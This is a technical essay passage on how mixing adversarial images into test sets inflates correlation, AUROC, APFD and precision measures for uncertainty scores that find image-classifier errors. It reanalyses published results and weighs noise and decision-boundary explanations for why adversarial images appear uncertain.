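The first column is the error share on MNIST of WLeNet, the most accurate network in the journal version. The ceiling rises steeply while errors are rare, flattens as they approach half the test set, and falls beyond 50%. Adding errors therefore raises the ceiling most for accurate classifiers, which are the ones for which testers most want extra errors.

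Statisticians call this ceiling the attainability problem. Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, trace it to the symmetry of measures such as Kendall's tau. A symmetric measure has to treat both directions alike, even though a continuous score can determine whether a prediction is right or wrong and a right-or-wrong label can't determine the score. They favour asymmetric measures such as Somers' D, which equals $2A-1$ for a two-valued outcome and reaches 1 for every perfect ranking.

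Ma and colleagues do not say which version of Kendall's tau they used, but their reported values rule out the original tau and tau-c, which leaves tau-b, the default in the Python library SciPy. The original tau can't exceed $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.5, and many of their correlations are higher than that. Tau-c, which SciPy also offers, can't exceed $4p(1-p)$. That limit is 0.28 on the clean CIFAR-10 images, where they report 0.32 for MaxP.

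### MaxP in the preprint, recalculated

The preprint reports Kendall correlations, not AUROCs, but the formula converts between the two. The calculation below uses the test set sizes in the preprint's caption (10,000 clean and 5,000 adversarial images) and assumes every adversarial image is misclassified. The "unchanged AUROC" column shows what tau-b would have been if MaxP had ranked the new errors as well as the natural ones.

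| Test set | Ceiling | Reported tau-b | Tau-b with unchanged AUROC | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0.38 | 0.32 | | 0.93 |
| + DeepFool | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| + FGSM | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| + JSMA | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clean | 0.36 | 0.31 | | 0.92 |
| + DeepFool | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| + FGSM | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
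| + JSMA | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10 with DeepFool, the larger error share alone would raise tau-b from 0.32 to 0.59, nearly four fifths of the reported increase to 0.66. The rest of the increase suggests that MaxP ranked the DeepFool errors better than the natural ones.

On Fashion-MNIST with DeepFool, tau-b rises from 0.31 to 0.43, while the implied AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.82. Ma and colleagues counted the tau-b of 0.43 among the stronger correlations. But if the AUROC calculation is right, MaxP was worse at finding the DeepFool errors than the natural ones.

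With 10,000 adversarial images instead of 5,000, the implied AUROCs for DeepFool are 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on Fashion-MNIST, so not knowing the number of images hardly matters here.

The preprint also reports Pearson correlations, which use the values of the scores and not only their order. On CIFAR-10 with DeepFool, MaxP's Pearson correlation rises from 0.44 to 0.86. This measure also depends on the error share. With a two-valued label, $r^2/(1-r^2)$ equals $p(1-p)d^2$, where $p$ is the error share and $d$ is the distance between the average scores of errors and correct predictions, in units of the spread within each group. If $d$ stayed the same, the extra errors would raise the correlation to 0.67. That figure is probably too high, because MaxP tends to vary more among errors than among correct predictions, so adding errors increases the spread. On CIFAR-10, then, a real improvement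 remains after allowing for the error share. On Fashion-MNIST the Pearson correlation rises from 0.49 to 0.55, less than the 0.73 that a constant $d$ would give, but unequal spreads could explain much of that gap.

### What tied scores do to the calculation

If a share $t$ of all pairs have tied uncertainty scores, the formula becomes

$$\tau_b \approx (2A-1)\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{1-t}},$$

where AUROC counts each tie as half. Ties reduce the denominator, so they make tau-b larger for the same AUROC. The implied AUROCs in the table assume no ties and are too high if there were any. Only the raw scores would settle the exact values.

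KL certainly had ties, because it is the same for every image with a unanimous dropout vote. On clean CIFAR-10 images, its correlation in the preprint is 0.42. This exceeds 0.38, the maximum without ties, so at least 18% of pairs must be tied. Ma and colleagues evidently noticed the problem, since in their retraining experiments they also tried a version of KL that used MaxP to break ties.

Ties cast doubt on KL's lead over MaxP on natural errors. If half of all pairs were tied on KL, its 0.42 would correspond to an AUROC of 0.89, lower than the 0.93 implied for MaxP without ties. The journal version has a more extreme case, WLeNet on clean MNIST images, where KL reaches 0.28 and MaxP 0.10, but the maximum without ties is 0.09. KL can reach 0.28 only if at least 89% of pairs are tied, as would happen if the votes were unanimous on about 94% of the images. KL's apparent advantage may therefore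 reflect the number of ties more than the quality of its ranking.

MaxP can also have ties. For the MNIST perceptron, its correlation on clean images is 0.28, above the ceiling of 0.17 for a score without ties. With adversarial images, its correlations reach 0.78, higher than a score without ties can get at any error share. The likely cause is rounding, because Ma and colleagues built their networks in Keras and TensorFlow, which by default use 32-bit numbers and so store a probability close enough to 1 as exactly 1.

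Ties could have produced the fall on Fashion-MNIST with DeepFool, but for the implied AUROC to have stayed level, at least 77% of the clean images would need exactly the same MaxP. The MNIST perceptron seems to have had about that many ties, though Fashion-MNIST is a harder dataset and the network was less accurate on it.

DSA is a better score for this calculation. It is a ratio of distances between activations, so exact ties should be rare. The next table applies the formula to the journal version's DSA results, using the FGSM sets with 10,000 clean and 10,000 misclassified images.

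| Network and data | Ceiling, clean | Tau-b, clean | Tau-b, + FGSM | Implied AUROC, clean | Implied AUROC, + FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.969 | 0.970 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.964 | 0.975 |
| WLeNet, MNIST | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.869 | 0.922 |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.860 | 0.912 |
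| WLeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.904 | 0.944 |
| VGG10, CIFAR-10 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.847 | 0.853 |
| NetInNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.892 | 0.929 |

For WLeNet on MNIST, a correlation of 0.09 is almost the maximum, even though it looks close to useless, and it corresponds to an AUROC of 0.986. The rise to 0.70 comes almost entirely from the extra errors. Across the eight networks, the change in the share of errors alone accounts for about 73% to 99% of DSA's increase. The implied AUROC also rises for every network, by at most 0.05, so the FGSM errors were somewhat easier for DSA to detect than natural errors.

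The correlations on clean data are also misleading for comparing datasets. Judged by tau-b, DSA seems much better at finding LeNet's errors on Fashion-MNIST (0.31) than on MNIST (0.13), but its implied AUROC is lower on Fashion-MNIST (0.860) than on MNIST (0.964).

The journal version's Carlini-Wagner results do not fit the stated 1,000 adversarial images per network. For VGG10, which has 801 natural errors, that number gives an error share of 16% and a ceiling of about 0.52, but Ma and colleagues report 0.705 for MaxP. Even a perfect ranking could reach that value only if about 45% of all pairs were tied. Ties are even less likely to explain the result for DSA, which reaches 0.70 on WLeNet's Carlini-Wagner set for MNIST, where the ceiling is 0.41. The results would make sense if those test sets had roughly as many adversarial images as clean ones, but the paper describes no such sets and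 does not explain the discrepancy.

### Pooling changes AUROC too

AUROC seems unaffected by the share of errors, because it compares errors only with correct predictions and ignores how many there are of each. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) explains that AUROC's probabilistic meaning stays the same at any class balance. If a tester drew more natural errors from the same distribution, the estimate of AUROC would become more precise, but its expected value would not change.

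Adversarial errors come from a different distribution, however. A mixed test set has up to four kinds of pairs, because both the error and the correct prediction can be clean or adversarial. Let $a$ be the share of errors that are clean inputs, and $b$ the share of correct predictions that are clean inputs. Sorting the pairs by origin gives

$$A_{\text{pool}} = ab\,A_{cc} + a(1-b)\,A_{ca} + (1-a)b\,A_{ac} + (1-a)(1-b)\,A_{aa}.$$

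The first subscript gives the origin of the error, and the second gives the origin of the correct prediction. For example, $A_{ac}$ is the probability that a successful attack gets a higher uncertainty score than a correctly classified clean image. $A_{cc}$ is the ordinary AUROC on the clean test set. The formula follows from the pairwise definition of AUROC in Walz and colleagues, with ties again counted as half.

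The earlier table of 100 clean and 100 adversarial inputs provides a check on the weighted average. It had 10 natural errors and 60 successful attacks, so $a$ is 1/7. It also had 90 correct clean predictions and 40 failed attacks, so $b$ is 9/13. A detector that flags every adversarial input and nothing else has $A_{cc}=A_{aa}=0.5$, $A_{ac}=1$ and $A_{ca}=0$. The weighted average is then 0.77, which matches the value given with the table. Comparisons between successful attacks and correct clean predictions contribute most of this, 0.59.

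When every attack succeeds, as in the mixed test sets of Ma and colleagues, no adversarial predictions are correct, so $b=1$. Only two terms remain, one comparing natural errors with correctly classified clean images and the other comparing successful attacks with those same images.

Suppose a classifier gets 9,200 clean images right and 800 wrong, and an uncertainty score has an AUROC of 0.92 on them. A tester adds 10,000 successful attacks. The natural errors now make up 800 of 10,800 errors, so the clean AUROC has a weight of 7.4% and the comparison with the attacks has 92.6%. If the score separates the attacks from the correct clean images with an AUROC of 0.99, the pooled AUROC is

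$$0.074\times0.92+0.926\times0.99\approx0.985.$$

If the uncertainty score separates adversarial errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of only 0.30, as it might when an attack makes the network confidently wrong, the pooled AUROC is about 0.35. The score is still just as good at finding natural errors.

The pooled result also depends on how many adversarial images the tester makes. With 1,000 successful attacks instead of 10,000, the first case gives 0.96. With 10,000 attacks, the natural errors have so little weight that a score 0.02 worse than another on them needs to be only about 0.002 better on the attacks to have the better pooled result.

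DeepGini's mixed test set contained nearly 40,000 successful attacks and fewer than 1,000 natural errors, so the natural errors had less than 3% of the weight in the pooled AUROC. The AUROCs of 0.991 for Gini and 0.34 for the count of activated neurons therefore reflect almost entirely how well each metric separated attacks from correctly classified clean images.

The formula can also be applied in reverse to the AUROCs implied for the preprint. This gives estimated AUROCs of about 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.80 on Fashion-MNIST for using MaxP to separate DeepFool images from correctly classified clean images. As before, ties in MaxP would lower these estimates.

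### Average precision and labelling budgets

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are errors. If a threshold flags a share $r$ of the errors and a share $f$ of the correct predictions, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)f}.$$

If a threshold flags 80% of errors and 10% of correct predictions, its precision is 7% when errors make up 1% of the test set. Precision rises to 41% when the error share is 8%, and to 90% when it is 54%, as in the example with 10,000 attacks. The score and threshold are the same in all three cases, and precision rises only because errors make up more of the test set.

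Average precision also depends on the share of errors, because its chance level equals that share. An average precision of 0.54 would be a strong result on the example's clean images, where chance is 0.08, but no better than chance on the mixture.

Average precision and AUROC can rank two uncertainty scores differently. According to *Resolving power* (2023), the two measures agree if one score's curve lies above the other's throughout, but can disagree when the curves cross. Average precision is then higher for the score that does better near the top of the ranking, where few correct predictions have been flagged. This suits a tester who can label only the first few hundred inputs. But the paper also warns that the precision-recall curve is an imprecise estimate in small samples with few positives, which is what a tester has with an accurate classifier and no adversarial data.

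The error share affects the number of errors found within a labeling budget even more visibly. Suppose the tester in the example can label 1,000 images. On the clean test set, the tester would find about 80 errors by choosing images at random and all 800 by using a perfect score. On the mixture, the tester would find about 540 at random and 1,000 with a perfect score. The perfect score's advantage shrinks from tenfold to less than twofold, even though the count for every score can increase. If the tester instead reports the share of all errors found, the perfect score's result drops from 100% to 9%, because the mixture contains 10,800 errors and the tester can label only 1,000 images.

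APFD averages over all budgets, but this does not remove the effect. Credit analysts use an equivalent measure to see how well a rating finds borrowers who will default. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009) rescales it by the area of a perfect ranking, $1-p/2$, and gets $2A-1$, which no longer depends on $p$. In terms of AUROC, the raw version is

$$\text{APFD}=(1-p)A+\frac{p}{2}.$$

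This explains why a perfect ordering of the DeepGini mixture, which is about 80% errors, scores only 0.60. The table shows how the measures change in the example with 800 natural errors and 10,000 attacks.

| Measure | Clean only | Attacks separated at 0.99 | Attacks separated at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error share | 8% | 54% | 54% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.985 | 0.35 |
| Tau-b, without ties | 0.32 | 0.68 | −0.22 |
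| Raw APFD | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Precision of a random choice | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

In the middle column, tau-b rises from 0.32 to 0.68 while raw APFD falls, even though both are computed from the same ranking of the same images. Ma and colleagues report similar values for MaxP on CIFAR-10, so an ordinary uncertainty score and easily detected attacks are enough to produce an increase of that size.

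*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* argues that whether a measure should depend on the error share varies with the context. A tester who wants to know how many errors they will find by labelling 1,000 images needs a measure that takes the share into account. But the share in the test set then has to match the share in the unlabelled data the tester will face, and in a mixed test set it depends on how many adversarial images someone chose to generate.

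## Whether the scores detect the perturbation or the error

When every added image is a successful attack, the pooled AUROC mostly measures how well a score separates those attacks from correctly classified clean images. A score could do that by detecting the perturbation, which would not show whether it can detect natural errors, or by detecting something that errors of all kinds share. Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons why adversarial images look uncertain but do not test one against the other.

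### What the two explanations predict

The uncertainty may come from unfamiliar noise (the noise explanation) or from where the attack stops (the boundary explanation). These explanations lead to different predictions for three kinds of input.

| Input | Noise explanation | Boundary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attack | Uncertain, since it carries the same kind of noise | Uncertain only if it ended near the boundary |
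| Random noise of the same size | Uncertain | About as confident as the clean image |
| High-confidence attack | Uncertain, and more so as the perturbation grows | Confident |

The prediction for random noise comes from geometry. If the boundary near an image is roughly flat, an attack of length $r$ can move the image straight towards it by $r$. A random change of the same length is mostly parallel to the boundary, and typically moves the image towards or away from it by only about $r/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so this is about 1/55 of the distance the attack can move it.

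In their preprint, Ma and colleagues ran FGSM on ten images, and the uncertainty scores rose from step to step. For the journal version, they attacked 600 images and computed the rank correlation between each score and the step number. The correlation was strong for the uncertainty and surprise scores, strongest for the weighted variance, and weak or irregular for neuron coverage. These results fit both explanations, because each step adds to the perturbation and brings the image closer to the boundary.

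### A detector that responds only to perturbations

A mixed test set can give a detector credit for detecting perturbations, and a detector that flags every perturbed image and nothing else shows how much. The earlier test set, for example, has 9,200 correctly classified clean images, 800 misclassified clean images and 10,000 successful attacks.

On the clean images alone, the AUROC is again 0.5. On the whole test set, the detector ranks each of the 10,000 adversarial errors above each correct prediction and ties on the 800 natural errors. Its AUROC for misclassification is therefore

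$$\frac{10{,}000\times 1+800\times 0.5}{10{,}800}\approx 0.96.$$

Tau-b flatters the detector too. When the score and the label both have only two values, tau-b equals their ordinary correlation, which here is 0.92. None of the scores in the journal version of Ma and colleagues' paper has a correlation that high on any mixed test set. (The many ties help the detector, as they helped KL.)

The result depends on the tester removing the failed attacks or using an attack that never fails. If 5,000 of the attacks fail and stay in the test set as correct predictions, the detector scores them the same as the successful attacks and higher than the natural errors.

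| Successful attacks out of 10,000 | Errors in the test set | Correct predictions | AUROC for misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,800 | 9,200 | 0.963 |
| 9,000 | 9,800 | 10,200 | 0.910 |
| 5,000 | 5,800 | 14,200 | 0.755 |
| 1,000 | 1,800 | 18,200 | 0.531 |
| 0 | 800 | 19,200 | 0.240 |

The detector is the same in every row, but its AUROC varies. A score that ranked errors above correct predictions 92% of the time, regardless of where either image came from, would have an AUROC of 0.92 in every row. Even an AUROC of 0.755 could make the detector seem moderately useful, so keeping the failed attacks in the test set isn't enough if the tester reports only the pooled AUROC. On the adversarial images alone, the detector's AUROC is 0.5 whenever the set contains both successful and failed attacks.

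### Ma and colleagues' test on adjacent images

Ma and colleagues ran that kind of test. For the preprint, they attacked 100 randomly chosen images per dataset with FGSM and kept two versions of each: the final image, which the network misclassified, and the one from the step before, which it still classified correctly. They then correlated each score with correctness over the 200 images. Positive correlations are again in the expected direction.

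| Score | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Variance | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Weighted variance | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| MaxP | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| LSA | −0.14 | 0.02 |
| DSA | −0.05 | −0.06 |

The paper reports that "none of the metrics perform well" on either dataset and concludes that the uncertainty scores lose their capability on adversarial images. This is right for Fashion-MNIST, where every correlation is below 0.1. With 100 images in each group, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of that size.

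On CIFAR-10, the table contradicts the text. The correlations for KL and variance are higher than they were with DeepFool images in the mixed CIFAR-10 test set (0.58 and 0.55), and the paper calls those correlations strong. If there are no ties, the variance score's correlation of 0.65 implies an AUROC of about 0.96. MaxP was the only uncertainty score that did badly.

Near-zero correlations would not show that a score had been detecting noise, either. Suppose there are two classes, and an attack reduces the log-odds of the true class by 1.5 at each step. For an image that starts at 4.0, MaxP goes from 0.98 to 0.92, then 0.73, and the label flips at the next step with a MaxP of 0.62. For an image that starts at 3.5, the values are 0.97, 0.88 and 0.62, and the label flips with a MaxP of 0.73. The last two correct predictions and the two errors therefore have the same MaxP values, 0.62 and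 0.73, and the AUROC is 0.5. Noise plays no part in this result. MaxP depends only on the distance to the boundary, so it is the same for two images equally far from it on opposite sides. A low correlation would also be expected if the score detected noise, since one more step adds little noise.

Neither explanation predicts the high CIFAR-10 values for KL and variance. The attack may fit its perturbation to the full network. Switching off neurons would then undo some successful attacks in some passes, making the predicted labels disagree, while correctly classified images would keep their label in most passes. The Fashion-MNIST network was trained with dropout, but the CIFAR-10 network was not, and Ma and colleagues added its dropout layers for the test. That could explain why the two datasets differ, though no experiment in the paper checks it.

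### The larger test in the journal version

The journal version uses all the intermediate images from attacks on 600 originals instead of only the single preceding step. FGSM produced 3,603 intermediate images and Carlini-Wagner over 18,000 (18,148 in the text, 18,418 in a figure caption). Ma and colleagues pooled these with the final images and computed Kendall correlations for all eight networks. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations.

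| Score | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| MaxP | 0.66 to 0.71 | 0.44 to 0.66 |
| Weighted variance | 0.45 to 0.71 | 0.15 to 0.63 |
| KL | 0.23 to 0.70 | 0.06 to 0.51 |
| Variance | 0.24 to 0.65 | 0.06 to 0.53 |
| DSA | 0.43 to 0.63 | 0.18 to 0.59 |
| LSA | 0.06 to 0.58 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Neuron coverage | −0.12 to 0.29 | −0.10 to 0.06 |

MaxP has the highest correlation in 13 of the 16 combinations of network and attack. Its correlations for FGSM are about as high as on the mixed test sets. Ma and colleagues therefore soften their conclusion and write that the scores lose only "part of their capability" on adversarial images.

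They do not report the share of errors, only that between 66% and 100% of the intermediate images were correctly classified. Whatever that share is, the correlation for a score without ties cannot exceed 0.71, so the reported correlations give a lower bound on AUROC. If MaxP had no ties, its AUROC was at least 0.97 for every network with FGSM and at least 0.81 with Carlini-Wagner. Ties, which MaxP seems to have had on the MNIST perceptron, would lower these bounds. Even so, MaxP clearly did more than flag perturbed images, since a score that only flagged them would have a correlation of zero here.

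The choice of correct images probably explains much of the change from the preprint. In the two-class example, the intermediate images have MaxP values of 0.92, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.62. Including all four raises the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.75, because the two earlier images lie well inside the correct class. Carlini-Wagner produced about 30 intermediate images per original, against six for FGSM, so its steps were smaller and more of the correct images would have been close to the boundary. Ma and colleagues similarly attribute the weaker Carlini-Wagner results to smaller differences between intermediate and final images.

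This account works well for Fashion-MNIST. The preprint's network and the journal version's WLeNet have the same accuracy, 92.88%, and MaxP's correlation rises from 0.03 with adjacent images to 0.68 with all FGSM steps. On CIFAR-10, the dropout scores should also rise, because earlier steps should be easier to tell from errors. Instead, between the preprint and the similar VGG network in the journal version, KL falls from 0.64 to 0.23 and the variance score from 0.65 to 0.25. A low error share is unlikely to be the reason, because MaxP reaches 0.70 on the same images. The journal version deserves more weight because the preprint result comes from only 200 images and one network, but the reversal remains unexplained.

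The larger test also does not show whether a score responds to the error or to the size of the perturbation. A final image has been through more steps than the images before it, so a score that measured only how far an image had moved from the original would also correlate with error. Ma and colleagues write that the scores respond more to adversarial noise than to the classification result, which goes further than the data allow. The claim is plausible for KL and the variance score on several networks, but the correlations computed only on adversarial images give it little support for MaxP with FGSM.

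### Random noise as a control

The cleanest way to test the noise explanation is to add random noise of the same size. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Tuna, Catak and Eskil, includes such noise, though its aim was to build an attack detector. For each adversarial image, the test set also contains the original and a copy with Gaussian noise on a similar scale. The researchers measured how well each uncertainty score separated the adversarial images from the clean and noisy ones together. The label is therefore whether the image was attacked, not whether the classifier erred.

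They report no separate result for the noisy images, but the pooled AUROC limits what it could have been. Half of the non-adversarial images are noisy, so

$$A_{\text{pooled}}=\tfrac12\left(A_{\text{clean}}+A_{\text{noisy}}\right),$$

where $A_{\text{noisy}}$ is the probability that an adversarial image scores higher than a noisy one. If random noise raised uncertainty as much as the attack did, $A_{\text{noisy}}$ would be 0.5, and the pooled AUROC could not exceed 0.75. The table shows the results at the smaller of two perturbation limits for each dataset. "Variance" is the variation between 50 dropout passes, and "entropy" is the entropy of their average prediction.

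| Dataset | DeepFool, variance | DeepFool, entropy | Carlini-Wagner, variance | Carlini-Wagner, entropy | FGSM, variance | FGSM, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

All the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner values are well above 0.75. The variance score's 0.94 on CIFAR-10 means that $A_{\text{noisy}}$ was at least 0.88, because $A_{\text{clean}}$ is at most 1. Even the lowest value for these two attacks, 0.85, means that $A_{\text{noisy}}$ was at least 0.70. Gaussian noise on this scale therefore raised uncertainty less than the attacks did, as the boundary explanation predicts.

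The FGSM results are less clear. The CIFAR-10 values are below 0.75, so the noisy images may have had uncertainty scores as high as the attacked ones. But the values could also be this low if neither the noise nor the attack raised uncertainty much, or if many of the attacks failed. The boundary explanation doesn't predict high uncertainty here, because one-step FGSM isn't designed to move images to the boundary.

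Tuna, Catak and Eskil also attacked one image with the basic iterative method at increasing strengths. Uncertainty peaked roughly where the label changed, then fell as the attack grew stronger. If the noise explanation were right, uncertainty should have kept rising. Hendrycks and Gimpel found high MaxP on pure random noise, which is further evidence that unfamiliar input does not necessarily make a network less confident.

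### Unfamiliar images and ambiguous images

A related but more careful explanation than the noise one depends on where images lie in the space of possible pixel values. Natural images fill only a tiny part of this space, often pictured as a thin curved surface, or manifold. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, start from the hypothesis that adversarial images lie off this manifold, where no training data constrained the network. If so, random noise may not have the same effect as an attack, because the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

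They distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from poorly determined network weights, typically where training data are scarce. The entropy of the average prediction mixes the two. Mutual information is meant to isolate the epistemic part. With $T$ dropout passes that give the predictions $p_1,\dots,p_T$ and the average $\hat p$, it is

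$$I = H(\hat p)-\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}H(p_i).$$

Suppose a network with two classes makes two passes over each of three images.

| Image | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Entropy of the average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.69 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Confidently classified | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.06 | 0 |

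Entropy is high for both ambiguous and unfamiliar images. Mutual information is high only for unfamiliar images, where each pass gives a confident prediction but the predictions differ between passes. Smith and Gal warn that an adversarial detector based on entropy will also flag ambiguous images that have not been attacked. Flagging these images makes sense when the goal is to find errors, however, because the network may well misclassify them.

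They also show why dropout variance, which they call ad hoc, works for adversarial detection. Replacing $\log p$ in the mutual information with its first-order approximation, $p-1$, gives the variance score multiplied by the number of classes. For the unfamiliar image, this approximation gives 0.48 instead of 0.64.

In Tuna, Catak and Eskil's CIFAR-10 results, the variance score detected attacked images better than entropy did, with 0.94 against 0.89 for DeepFool and 0.94 against 0.88 for Carlini-Wagner. If the images were merely ambiguous, variance should have done much worse than entropy. The dropout passes therefore disagreed about these images. This could mean that the images lie off the manifold, but the passes will also disagree about an image close to a boundary if dropping neurons shifts the boundary slightly. The comparison weakens only the narrowest form of the boundary explanation,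 in which every pass splits its probability evenly between two classes.

Smith and Gal also derive a limit to the manifold hypothesis. Attacks raise the probability of a wrong class or lower that of the right one, which tends to reduce the entropy of the prediction. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction. Once an attack has made the network confident across the dropout passes, both entropy and mutual information must therefore be low, however far the image lies from natural ones. Smith and Gal cite meaningless images that networks classify with confidence, and they report regions away from the training data where dropout's uncertainty estimates are too low.

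Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) reached a compatible result with a different method in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*. Because the uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks changes too abruptly for their analysis, they used a Gaussian process classifier, a smooth probabilistic model, instead. They found that confidence and uncertainty can both look normal when the prediction is wrong, so neither measure necessarily reveals an adversarial perturbation.

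### Scores and filters based on the training distribution

If adversarial images are unfamiliar to the network, a score that measures distance from the training data should detect them well. *Uncertainty Measurement of Deep Learning System based on the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Hwang and Shin, 2024) proposes such a score. It approximates the smallest convex region that contains the network's pre-softmax outputs for the training images. An image's score is the distance from its own output to that region, divided by a margin based on the typical spacing of the training points.

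Hwang and Shin compared their distance score with DSA and the Gini score. For adversarial detection, they used four attacks and trained a logistic classifier on the scores, as Kim and colleagues had done with surprise values. The distance score was the best at separating adversarial from clean inputs on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But it had the weakest correlation of the three with whether predictions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were correct. Hwang and Shin attribute this to the score measuring only distance, while Gini uses the output probabilities and DSA uses the predicted class.

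Their retraining results show the same split. Adding images with high distance scores improved accuracy on adversarial images the most. On the original CIFAR-100 test images, adding them helped more than adding a random selection but less than adding images chosen with DSA or Gini. An evaluation on adversarial data would therefore favour the distance score, even though DSA or Gini would be more useful to a tester looking for natural errors.

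Adversarial images evidently differ from clean ones in ways that the output probabilities don't reflect. Hwang and Shin detected adversarial images best when they combined their distance score with Gini. They suggest that Gini detects images inside the training region but near a decision boundary, while the distance score detects images that lie outside that region and that the network classifies too confidently.

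Software testers face a similar problem with generated tests in general, because a generated image may fall outside the network's task, and an error on it then reveals little about the network. In *Cats are not fish*, Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue that testing tools should take the training distribution into account. They report that considering the distribution in both testing and retraining outperformed retraining that ignored it by up to 21.5%.

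*Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* (Berend, 2021), a short follow-up, gives counts for tests made by applying geometric and colour changes to training images. Neuron coverage or DeepGauge's finer coverage measure guided the search. An OOD detector then rejected any test whose OOD score exceeded the 99th percentile for the training data.

| Dataset and coverage measure | Wrongly classified tests, before and after | Reduction | Correctly classified tests, before and after | Reduction |
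|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, neuron coverage | 24,646 to 10,983 | 55% | 1,113 to 425 | 62% |
| CIFAR-10, finer measure | 3,656 to 3,299 | 10% | 59,255 to 58,932 | 1% |
| MNIST, neuron coverage | 12,332 to 10,757 | 13% | 999 to 208 | 79% |
| MNIST, finer measure | 2,395 to 2,210 | 8% | 16,370 to 16,413 | none |

These counts show that an OOD label doesn't always match an error label. With neuron coverage, the filter removed a larger share of the correctly classified tests than of the errors on both datasets, so an OOD score would have been a poor guide to which of those tests the network got wrong. The counts can't show how many adversarial images are OOD, because these tests are not adversarial images. The percentages need care because the last row gains 43 correct tests. A filter applied to a fixed set can't add any, so the OOD check must also have changed which tests the search produced.

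Berend retrained on the original training data plus 10,000 generated errors and measured accuracy on 2,000 other errors. Retraining with errors that passed the OOD check gave 10.05% higher accuracy than retraining with errors picked without the check, and retraining with only OOD errors reduced accuracy by 54.62% on average.

### How well each explanation fits

The noise explanation, as Ma and colleagues stated it, is poorly supported. Random noise did not raise uncertainty as much as DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner did, and a larger perturbation can restore the network's confidence. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that attacks leave unusual patterns in a network's internal values and that scores measuring distance from the training data can detect them. Those scores are the most likely to be credited with detecting errors when they have detected perturbations. MaxP, entropy and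 Gini carry the same risk only to the extent that the attack lowers confidence.

For these three scores, the boundary explanation fits most of the evidence, including the peak in uncertainty where the label changes and MaxP's failure on adjacent Fashion-MNIST images. It also explains why MaxP can detect both natural and adversarial errors, since many natural errors lie near a boundary too. The exception is the preprint's Fashion-MNIST result with DeepFool, where MaxP seemed to rank adversarial errors less well than natural ones. The journal version did not reproduce this result. With DeepFool images from a network of the same accuracy, MaxP's correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.43 in the preprint.

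## How attack strength and stopping rules change the result

If adversarial images get high uncertainty scores because most attacks stop near the decision boundary, an attack that continues further past it should produce errors that MaxP, entropy and Gini miss. Adversarial errors would then range from very easy to almost impossible to detect, as in these three predictions from a three-class network.

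| Prediction | Probabilities | Correct? | MaxP | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-stopping attack | (0.51, 0.48, 0.01) | No | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Hard clean image | (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | Yes | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| High-confidence attack | (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) | No | 0.998 | 0.004 |

A tester who labels images in order of their Gini scores finds the boundary error first. The confident error comes last, among the predictions that look safest. (Entropy puts the first two almost level, at 0.742 and 0.746, but it also ranks the confident error far below both.)

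This difference can decide the result for a whole test set. In the earlier example with 800 natural errors and 10,000 successful attacks, the pooled AUROC would be 0.994 if every attack scored higher than every correct prediction and 0.07 if every attack scored lower.

### Attacks that aim only at the label

In *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020) measured how close to the boundary common attacks end. They ran four attacks on four networks, using the default settings of a standard software package. For each attack, they compared 9,000 successful adversarial images with 9,000 clean images that the network classified correctly. The table gives the average of one of their scores, the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is close to zero near a boundary.

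| Network and data | Clean, correct | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.990 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.186 | 0.012 |
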